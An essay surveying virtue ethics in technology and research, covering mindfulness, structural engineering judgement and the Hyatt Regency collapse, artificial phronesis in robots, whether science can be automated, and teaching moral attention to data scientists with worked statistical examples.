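Martin (2021), in *Mindful Technology*, concentrates on one virtue, mindfulness. He begins with its popularity, noting that admirers recommend it for stress, sport, school and work. He quotes a psychologist who traces "virtually all of our problems" to a lack of it, but he calls such claims overblown. He discusses Buddhist and psychological ideas of mindfulness at length, but uses the word in an everyday sense, to mean paying attention to what matters in light of relevant values.

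Martin's version of mindfulness requires judgement, because a person's values determine what deserves attention. Popular guides, by contrast, often describe mindfulness as watching one's thoughts without judging them. Elsewhere, Martin gives the examples of good drivers, who are mindful of safety, and good doctors, who are mindful of the social effects of prescribing opioids. A mindful driver may notice a phone buzzing on the passenger seat and leave it alone.

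Attention by itself is not a virtue, since a designer might give complete attention to keeping teenagers on an app past midnight. Martin says that mindfulness is a virtue when the values behind it are sound and the person applies them with good judgement. It helps people to act on their other values but cannot replace them. This modest claim explains why mindfulness could not solve virtually all our problems.

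### The engineer's decisions

Jon Alan Schmidt, a structural engineer, thinks that even routine technical choices have ethical consequences. His chapter builds on a framework he worked out in detail in *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics* (Schmidt 2014). He observes there that four of the documents structural engineers consult all the time run to nearly 4,000 pages, while the American Society of Civil Engineers' code of ethics fills six. He doubts that many engineers look at the code regularly, and he wants them to see ethics as part of the work they already do.

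His argument depends on who bears the risk. Any risky decision involves somebody who makes it, somebody who may suffer harm and somebody who hopes to gain. A climber choosing a route is all three. When an engineer chooses the size of a beam, the client gains and the people underneath may get hurt. The calculation itself contains a judgement about how much danger to accept. Structural engineers have typically divided the stress at which steel starts to yield, F, by a safety factor of 1.67:

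allowable stress = F / 1.67 ≈ 0.6F.

A safety factor larger than the standard 1.67 would make a building safer but more expensive. Schmidt explains that engineers use 1.67 because it usually works. No theory proves that this figure is right, and engineers still have to recognize the unusual buildings that need a larger one.

Schmidt identifies three goods of engineering: safety, sustainability and efficiency. They often conflict, but all serve what he considers the profession's purpose, the material well-being of all people. He departs from MacIntyre, who explains virtues through the goods internal to a practice. Unlike chess, which can exist for the sake of its players, engineering has to benefit outsiders. A taste for daring bridges would therefore not count as an engineering virtue if it made the bridges more dangerous, even if engineers admired it.

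The moral virtues Schmidt names correspond to what engineers do about risk. Engineers should be objective in assessing it, careful in managing it and honest in telling people about it. Engineering judgement, his version of phronesis, balances these demands in a particular case. The philosopher Michael Davis hesitates to call this judgement a virtue, because virtues such as courage concern the whole of life, while engineering judgement concerns one discipline. Schmidt replies that virtues can belong to particular practices. That fits his theory, but it leaves open whether an engineer with excellent technical judgement will also have good judgement about people.

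In Structure magazine's *The Logic of Ingenuity, Part 1*, Schmidt explains why this judgement matters so much for buildings. A manufacturer can test a prototype until it breaks, but builders can rarely construct a trial version of a hotel. The engineer has to test a model instead and decide which features of the structure to include. Schmidt (2017), in *The Logic of Ingenuity, Part 4*, extends the idea to ethics. Someone deciding how to act also needs a model of the situation, often a story, and can go wrong by leaving out what matters.

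### A change to a hanger rod

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd at a tea dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 180. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) describes the design change that contributed to it.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, continuous steel rods ran down from the roof and supported both. The fabricator asked to replace each rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the walkway below.

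Each walkway puts a load W on a rod. With a continuous rod, the roof carries 2W and the connection at the fourth-floor beam carries only W, because the lower walkway hangs from the rod. With two rods, the roof still carries 2W, but the fourth-floor connection also carries 2W, because the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam. It is as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go to hold the other's legs.

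The building code required the new connection to carry 40.7 kips (a kip is a thousand pounds of force). Tests after the collapse showed that it could carry 18.6. The code would have required the connection in the original design to carry about 20 kips, so that design also fell a little short, but Bernhardt reports that its connection would have held the actual load that evening.

Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The project manager approved the change on condition that the fabricator submit a formal request, which never came. A technician asked about the strength of the steel in the rods, and the manager answered from memory. An outside draughtsman, working from a sketch that gave no loads, assumed somebody had already designed the connection. The schedule was also fast, and construction often ran ahead of the design. Two engineers later lost their licences.

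In Schmidt's terms, an objective assessment would have started with the calculation above, which takes a minute. Care would have meant thinking about the people who would stand under the walkways and treating the technician's question as a reason to look again. Honesty required somebody to say that nobody had checked the connection. All of this was part of the engineering, since the moral failure was largely a failure to do a calculation.

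Bernhardt's remedies, however, are mostly procedures, such as independent checks of every calculation and closer review of the fabricator's drawings. A checker of ordinary character could have found the error by following them. This counts against Schmidt's complaint that ever more detailed codes are a misguided way to ensure competent work. But the Hyatt project already had a procedure for approving the change, and it failed because nobody followed it through. Bernhardt also asks what would have happened if the engineers had not been overloaded. An employer who takes virtue seriously would give engineers enough time to be careful.

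Schmidt goes too far when he says that nobody can be both a competent engineer and an unethical one. In ENR's *Your Practice Is Your Ethics*, he mentions Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. The engineers responsible were dishonest but competent, since they wrote software that detected an official test and reduced the car's emissions while it lasted.

### Artificial phronesis

In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, asks whether a machine could exercise practical judgement. He describes phronesis as a skill at dealing with the ethics of social situations that most people can acquire, but only with practice. Artificial phronesis would be this skill in a machine. He thinks that designers of social robots must find a way to produce it, or their attempt to bring robots into daily life will fail.

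A robot in the home of a man who refuses his evening pills could remind him again, ask why, call a nurse, tell his family or leave him alone. The best choice depends on what the pills are for, whether he is confused, and whether he refused them yesterday. Because so many actions are possible in any situation, a robot that picked from a short list of approved responses would not have what Sullins is looking for.

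In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots*, Sullins (2023) discusses inner speech, the silent conversation with oneself that helps people notice the important parts of a problem. Engineers have built robots with something similar. Sullins calls this a step towards artificial phronesis, which implies that a robot would need more than inner speech to achieve it.

In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor sets demanding requirements for phronesis. A being with phronesis understands morality in general and can perceive what matters in a particular situation. It also has appropriate emotions, a sense of proportion and moral imagination, and it can deliberate prudently and choose. Vallor says that artificial agents have none of these. She wrote this before the current language models, which can discuss a dilemma like the one about the pills in detail, so her claim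 about understanding and deliberation now needs more defence. Her claim about emotions is still plausible, since a machine can write a sympathetic sentence without feeling sympathy.

Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no such improvement could give an artificial system virtue in Aristotle's sense, because phronesis consists neither in following rules nor in generalizing from earlier cases. A robot designer could accept this and carry on, since the man with the pills needs a robot that responds as a wise person would, and he may not mind whether it is wise. Aristotle, however, held that a virtuous person must also act for the right reasons.

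### Can science be automated?

Ratti defends a similar limit for research. His short essay "Machine Learning, Automated Science, and Virtues" appeared in a 2019 Notre Dame collection and deals mainly with molecular genetics and genomics. Ratti argues in three steps:

1. Machine learning work in biology involves decisions that people cannot reduce to rules.
2. The researchers who make those decisions may therefore need a trained perception, which is a sort of phronesis.
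3. If they do, science cannot be automated.

For the first step he considers a program that has learned to find genes in human DNA from labelled examples. This method relies on new data having the same statistical distribution as the training data. Mouse DNA has a different distribution, so the program will probably do worse on it, though perhaps well enough for the purpose. Somebody has to notice the mismatch, work out what it means biologically and decide whether it matters. Another example is a program that sorts unlabelled data into groups. A researcher has to tell it how many groups to make, and biologists and computer scientists must then agree on what, if anything, each group represents.

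The second step uses Vallor's idea of perceptual responsiveness, a virtue of experimenters. It is the habit of letting the phenomenon guide the investigation, by noticing which measurements it suggests and making those likely to reveal the most. Two equally careful researchers may notice different things because their backgrounds and aims differ. This virtue resembles Caroline Herschel's eye for comets. Ratti's examples make it believable that people who work with machine learning need something like it.

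The last step of Ratti's argument does not follow. To say that a task cannot be reduced to rules may mean either that nobody can write useful instructions for it or that no machine can do it. Ratti's examples support only the first meaning, but his conclusion depends on the second. For example, nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognizing a cat in a photograph, but a system that runs on arithmetic can learn to give mostly right answers by adjusting millions of internal numbers to fit many labelled photographs. A machine might learn to spot mismatched data in the same way. Ratti also limits his claim to science understood as "a specific human activity". If science is human by definition, machines can't do it, but they might still make all the discoveries.

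The best reply on Ratti's behalf is that phronesis includes choosing ends and caring about them. Aristotle distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to find the means to any end, good or bad. A system could measure how badly the gene-finding program does on mouse DNA, but whether the result is good enough depends on what somebody wants it for. An error that hardly matters in a rough survey could be disastrous in a medical study. This is a good argument that machines lack phronesis, but a weaker one against automating science, because people could choose the ends and leave the rest to machines. To defend his conclusion, Ratti would have to show that researchers cannot settle their ends in advance and must keep deciding what is worth pursuing as the work goes on.

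Two results published in November 2026 bear on this. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Mathematicians have no written procedure for finding such a proof, so a machine can do some tasks that resist reduction to rules. But mathematicians had known the goal since 1859, and a computer could check whether the proof reached it. Research often has neither a known goal nor such a check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group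 Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. This fits the reply about ends, since which findings are key depends on what the research is for. But the failures of six models cannot show what later ones will do, so they cannot establish Ratti's conclusion that science cannot be automated at all.

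## Teaching virtue to researchers and data scientists

### Boxes to be checked

Researchers in the United States are taught to work responsibly mostly through courses on the responsible conduct of research (RCR), which the National Institutes of Health began to require in 1989 and the National Science Foundation in 1997. These courses cover matters such as authorship, conflicts of interest and the treatment of human and animal subjects, along with the offences of plagiarism and fabricating or falsifying data.

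In the book's last part, Jiin-Yu Chen examines what has gone wrong with research ethics courses. *Character comes from practice* (Bezuidenhout and Ratti, 2024) summarizes the chapter. The funding agencies required training but did not require universities to fund it, so good courses tend to depend on a champion. Some courses aim only to get researchers to follow rules, while others aim to change their character, which makes the results hard to compare. The original hope was to improve "behavior, character, and judgment". But because attendance is compulsory, researchers may come to see the courses as "meaningless boxes to be checked", and ethics as something that administrators add to research from outside.

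Bourgeois, in *Virtue Ethics and the Social Responsibilities of Researchers*, draws on a programme for doctoral students in science and engineering at Notre Dame. He objects that courses on the responsible conduct of research hardly touch the largest ethical issues, which concern the effects of research on society. Nyrup says that Chen and Bourgeois both recommend virtue ethics because it presents responsibility as part of doing science well. Otherwise researchers may regard it as an outside demand or an optional good deed. A student who records a failed experiment honestly because good chemists do so needs no further reason from an ethics office. Still, students can treat a compulsory course on virtue as a formality too.

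Louise Bezuidenhout and Dori Beeler's chapter is about how the shifting limits of science make such teaching difficult. They follow the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who held that people keep redrawing the boundary between science and other activities. In Nyrup's summary, they conclude that scientific virtue is the ability to deal flexibly with these shifts "without losing moral integrity". For example, a biologist who starts advising a company may find that her new colleagues have different ideas about what she should publish. This is an attractive description of a good scientist, but a teacher would still need to know which changes a person of integrity could accept.

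### Small decisions

Ratti's work on data ethics begins with the same complaint about RCR. In *What Does It Mean to Embed Ethics in Data Science?* (2020), Bezuidenhout and Ratti cited Chen's and Bourgeois's chapters in manuscript. They agreed with Chen that RCR courses had come to teach people to avoid known offences instead of pursuing excellence, and they mentioned Bourgeois's programme as an attempt at an alternative. They did not want the same problem in courses for data scientists, who use statistics and programming to draw conclusions from large collections of data.

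Much of the ethics that data scientists learn is macroethics, which relies on general principles, like fairness, and large public cases. A typical case is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Students can agree that this was wrong without learning anything about their own work. Bezuidenhout and Ratti observe that these cases often reduce the individual's role to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to use a platform.

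Microethics is the study of the moral weight of small, routine decisions. The idea comes from medicine, where Paul Komesaroff complained in 1995 that ethics teaching concentrated on extreme dilemmas such as euthanasia and ignored ordinary conversations between doctors and patients. A doctor who says "condition" instead of "disease" may give a patient a less frightening idea of her illness, and so affect her plans. Doctors make choices like this all day, usually without thinking of them as ethical.

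Bezuidenhout and Ratti combine microethics with virtue ethics and call the result "micro-virtue ethics". Data scientists repeat a few tasks, such as cleaning data and writing code, which suits the idea that virtues come from practice. If students learn to think about the ethics of a task each time they do it, this should become a habit. Bezuidenhout and Ratti acknowledge that the comparison with medicine is imperfect. A doctor can see how the patient reacts, but somebody cleaning a data set may never meet the people in it. Data scientists therefore also have to work out whom their decisions affect. Macroethics still has a place, since it explains why the small decisions matter.

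### Fifteen minutes at a time

Bezuidenhout designed the ethics teaching for the CODATA-RDA Schools for Research Data Science. These two-week schools began in 2016 and train early-career researchers, many of them from low- and middle-income countries. In the 2020 version, students had 3.5 hours of formal teaching on ethics and open science, plus 15-minute exercises tied to the technical modules. By the 2024 chapter, the formal teaching had grown to five hours, and 16 schools had trained more than 500 people.

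One exercise goes with the module on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Because of US trade law, GitHub restricts its services in sanctioned countries. The students vote on whether this is a reason not to use GitHub. They can answer that it isn't their problem, that the restrictions are probably justified, that it matters only if they work with researchers in those countries, or that it is unjust to shut researchers out. The vote starts a discussion, and the teachers hope students will remember it when they next use the site.

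Other discussions use Aristotle's idea of a mean. The instructor takes a task, such as drawing a graph with the programming language R, and asks how someone might do it badly. A researcher without the right training or software may produce a misleading graph, and one in a hurry may not check it. The instructors' notes connect the hurry with recklessness, which is reasonable, but connect the lack of training or software with sloth and apathy. That is unfair to a researcher whose university can't afford the software. A later session treats such problems more realistically. Students anonymously list the obstacles they face at home, such as remote professors or nowhere to archive data, and discuss where else they could find mentors and tools.

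Bezuidenhout and Ratti acknowledge that nobody acquires a virtue in two weeks. They aim for "proto-virtues", preliminary abilities that may become virtues with more practice, and point out that nobody expects a short programming course to produce an expert either. But a programming teacher can at least check whether the students' programs run. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2024 chapter reports any measured effect on students' conduct, and Nyrup mentions no such results from Chen's or Bourgeois's teaching. This is awkward because Bezuidenhout and Ratti criticize codes of conduct as ineffective, citing a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues of whether a professional code changed software developers' decisions, and their own method needs the same kind of test.

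### When a technical choice matters

With Mark Graves, then at Parexel AI Labs, Ratti worked out in more detail what data scientists should look for. *Cultivating Moral Attention* (Ratti and Graves 2021) focuses on moral attention, the ability to notice that a decision, including a technical one, matters ethically. People exercise it by imagining how their actions will shape what others can do and think.

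Almost every decision affects somebody, so Ratti and Graves use the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to pick out the important effects. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something one values. In a standard example, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A measure of well-being based only on food intake would miss this difference.

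Conversion factors are the personal, social or environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a resource into something they value. In *Microethics for healthcare data science*, Graves and Ratti (2021) give the example of a bicycle, which helps people in the Netherlands visit one another but is much less useful in a desert without suitable roads.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. Ratti and Graves hold that a technical decision deserves moral attention when it affects one of these capabilities. They use the list only to find such decisions and leave open what the data scientist should decide.

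Their real example is a commercial program that large American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers predicted patients' needs from the cost of their care. Sick people usually cost more to treat, but people who can't get to a doctor cost little however sick they are. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that the program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The designers had overlooked a conversion factor, access to healthcare, when they chose what to measure.

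### The scanned records

Ratti and Graves's main example is a data scientist who uses electronic health records to study the social conditions of patients with diabetes or heart disease. She finds that 80% of the records export cleanly. The other 20% are scans or faxes, which software must convert into text that takes a long time to clean. It would be more efficient to start with the clean records, but the scans may come mainly from small clinics in poor neighbourhoods, where the social conditions she is studying are different.

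Some invented numbers show what could go wrong. Suppose she wants to know how many of 10,000 patients have trouble getting fresh food:

| Records | Patients | Have trouble getting fresh food |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8,000 | 800 (10%) |
| Scanned | 2,000 | 800 (40%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,600 (16%) |

If she skips the scans, she will report 10% when the true figure is 16%. She will also miss half of the people who have the problem, although she has used four-fifths of the records. The error is the proportion of records she skipped, multiplied by the difference between the two groups:

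0.2 × (10% − 40%) = −6 percentage points.

More clean records would only make the wrong figure more precise. Skipping the scans would not distort the estimate if both groups had the same rate, and she can check this with fairly little work by converting a random sample of 200 scans. If about 80 of those patients (40%) have trouble getting fresh food, she can estimate the overall rate as 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

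A careful statistician might ask where the scans came from without thinking about ethics. Moral attention gives her another reason to ask, since leaving patients out may hide the lack of care in their neighbourhoods from the people who plan care. Some researchers prefer tidy data as a matter of policy. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, quote a 2021 article on predicting the course of cancer, in which the researchers say they selected people with "high-quality data", meaning plentiful, continuous and complete records.

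Critics often complain that virtue ethics gives no instructions, and "pay attention" is a vague instruction. Ratti and Graves give the usual reply that no list of rules could cover every situation. But a rule could easily cover the case of the scanned records. A team could require everyone to check a sample before leaving out any group of records. Training is more useful for problems that nobody has foreseen, and for deciding what to do after the check.

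### The missing tests

Ratti and Graves's second example, a programme to improve access to nutritious food for people with diabetes, is harder to turn into a rule. To measure the programme's effect, the organizers might enrol patients who already have regular blood glucose tests. Some patients have few tests because they can't afford them or can't easily reach a clinic. The same poverty may keep them from buying nutritious food, so the programme could exclude the people who need it most.

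Whether the researchers can correct for missing results depends on why the results are missing. Statisticians distinguish three possibilities:

- Missing completely at random means that the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples.
- Missing at random, a confusing name, means that the gaps depend only on things that the researchers have recorded. For example, one insurer may pay for fewer tests, and the records say who insures each patient.
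- Missing not at random means that the gaps depend on the missing values themselves, even after the researchers allow for everything they have recorded. This can happen if poverty both raises patients' glucose and keeps them from having it tested, and the records contain nothing about money.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two insurers each cover 1,000 patients. The average glucose level is 7 units among the first insurer's patients and 9 among the second's, so the overall average is 8. If 800 of the first group and 400 of the second have tests, the average of the available results is

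(800 × 7 + 400 × 9) / 1,200 ≈ 7.7.

Researchers can correct this by averaging each group separately and then giving the two groups equal weight, which brings the figure back to 8. This works if the tested patients in each group are typical of that group. But if the second insurer's sickest patients are the ones who skip tests, that group's measured average will be below 9, and the corrected figure will still be too low.

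Researchers can't tell which situation they are in from the test results alone, because the results that would settle it are missing. Ratti and Graves therefore recommend looking for differences in health, income and access to care between patients who have many tests and those who have few. If the records don't include such facts, researchers can estimate travel times to clinics or distances to shops that sell fresh food. Ratti and Graves say that if the groups look alike in the relevant ways, the researchers can treat the results as missing at random. That is a little too confident, since the groups could still differ in something that nobody recorded. But the example supports their larger claim that the technical decision requires knowledge of patients' lives.

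It also suggests a way to test the training. Teachers could give trained and untrained data scientists the same records, with a gap like this one hidden in them, and count how many in each group investigate it. This would be a start, though it would not show how people behave at work.

### Noticing and acting

Ratti and Graves concede that moral attention is not a full virtue, since it may improve people's reasoning without changing what they do. A data scientist may notice the problem with the scans and skip them anyway. Ratti and Graves still consider moral attention necessary for the other virtues, because nobody can be fair or courageous about a problem they haven't noticed.

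People who see the same problem can also disagree about what to do. Graves and Ratti discuss a program that searches health records for patients with heart disease. Its precision is the proportion of the patients it selects who have the disease, and its recall is the proportion of all patients with the disease whom it selects. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have it. A strict setting might select 50 people, 45 of them correctly, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. A looser setting might select 200, 90 of them correctly, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 90%. The strict setting misses 55 sick people, while the looser one selects 110 healthy people. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and Graves and Ratti accept that people with different values will handle such trade-offs differently. In their longer article, they want social scientists and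 the people affected to help design the system.

Another difficulty is that students of virtue need exemplars, people who already act well and can explain their reasons. Ratti and Graves admit that they know of no tradition of data scientists who teach ethics as part of their technical work. They offer questions about capabilities as a way to begin without one. These questions can prompt a student to think, but she can't learn from them why her answer was poor. Bezuidenhout and Ratti suggest that students look for exemplars among the leaders of online programming communities. Students can at least talk to these leaders, though some may lead because of their technical skill rather than their character.

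Even a data scientist with excellent character may have a manager who presses for quick results. In *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with working data scientists, Weaver (2026) argues that personal virtue and professional codes cannot deal with harms caused by the structure of organizations and society. Weaver wants ethics courses to teach about power and justice as well. *Questioning the Virtue of Virtue Ethics* (2018), an openly polemical chapter about social science, raises the worry that "virtue" is so poorly defined that powerful people can make it mean what suits them. The summer schools' session on obstacles partly answers Weaver, since it treats the workplace as a cause of bad conduct. But the advice to find a mentor elsewhere helps researchers cope with a bad workplace more than it helps them change it.

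### From character to audits

In their 2025 article, Ratti and Graves give organizations a larger role. They propose that companies carry out internal ethical audits of AI systems in four steps. First, the developers write a detailed account of how they built the system. Software then searches this account for passages relevant to conversion factors. Next, internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, study the results. Finally, the auditors meet the developers to discuss changes.

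The example is an AI system that chooses which patients with diabetes will receive nutritious meals at home. The auditors have to ask what a patient must already have to benefit. The plan may depend, for instance, on every patient having a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients do not have.

Ratti and Graves reuse the capabilities, conversion factors, scanned records and missing tests from the 2021 article, but not its language of virtue. "Virtue" and "moral attention" appear only in titles in the reference list. They still want developers to reflect on their daily choices, but they now rely on auditors and software to find many of the problems. This partly meets Weaver's objection, because an audit doesn't depend on one busy person's character. But internal auditors are also employees, so a company can ignore them just as it can ignore its data scientists.

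*Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, another paper from 2025, retains more of the virtue tradition. In it, Ratti distinguishes three activities: judging the tasks and goals of AI systems by outside standards such as human rights ("ethics and AI"), trying to build such standards into the systems ("ethics in AI"), and studying how AI systems and communal practices, such as medicine and education, shape each other ("ethics of AI"). He takes the idea of a communal practice from MacIntyre, uses Hicks and Stapleford's account of it, and cites *Science, Technology, and Virtues* when he describes science as a practice with high aspirations. The idea of a communal practice helps to explain what AI might damage, since people pursue much of what they value through such practices. Ratti does not say which virtues AI developers should have.

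Ratti has also become more sympathetic to general principles. In 2020 he and Bezuidenhout complained that such principles were hard to apply. He now thinks this complaint is often misplaced, because a principle works like part of a constitution, giving a general direction and leaving communities to develop more specific standards. This is a change of emphasis, since the 2020 article already treated macroethics and microethics as complementary, but the change weakens one of the original reasons for turning to virtue.

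He classes embedded ethics, the teaching of ethics inside technical courses, as a form of education rather than a fourth kind of AI ethics. Habituation still has a role here, since students who regularly meet ethical problems in their technical work should learn to anticipate them. Ratti cites a 2023 article by Kopec and colleagues on how to measure the effect of such teaching.
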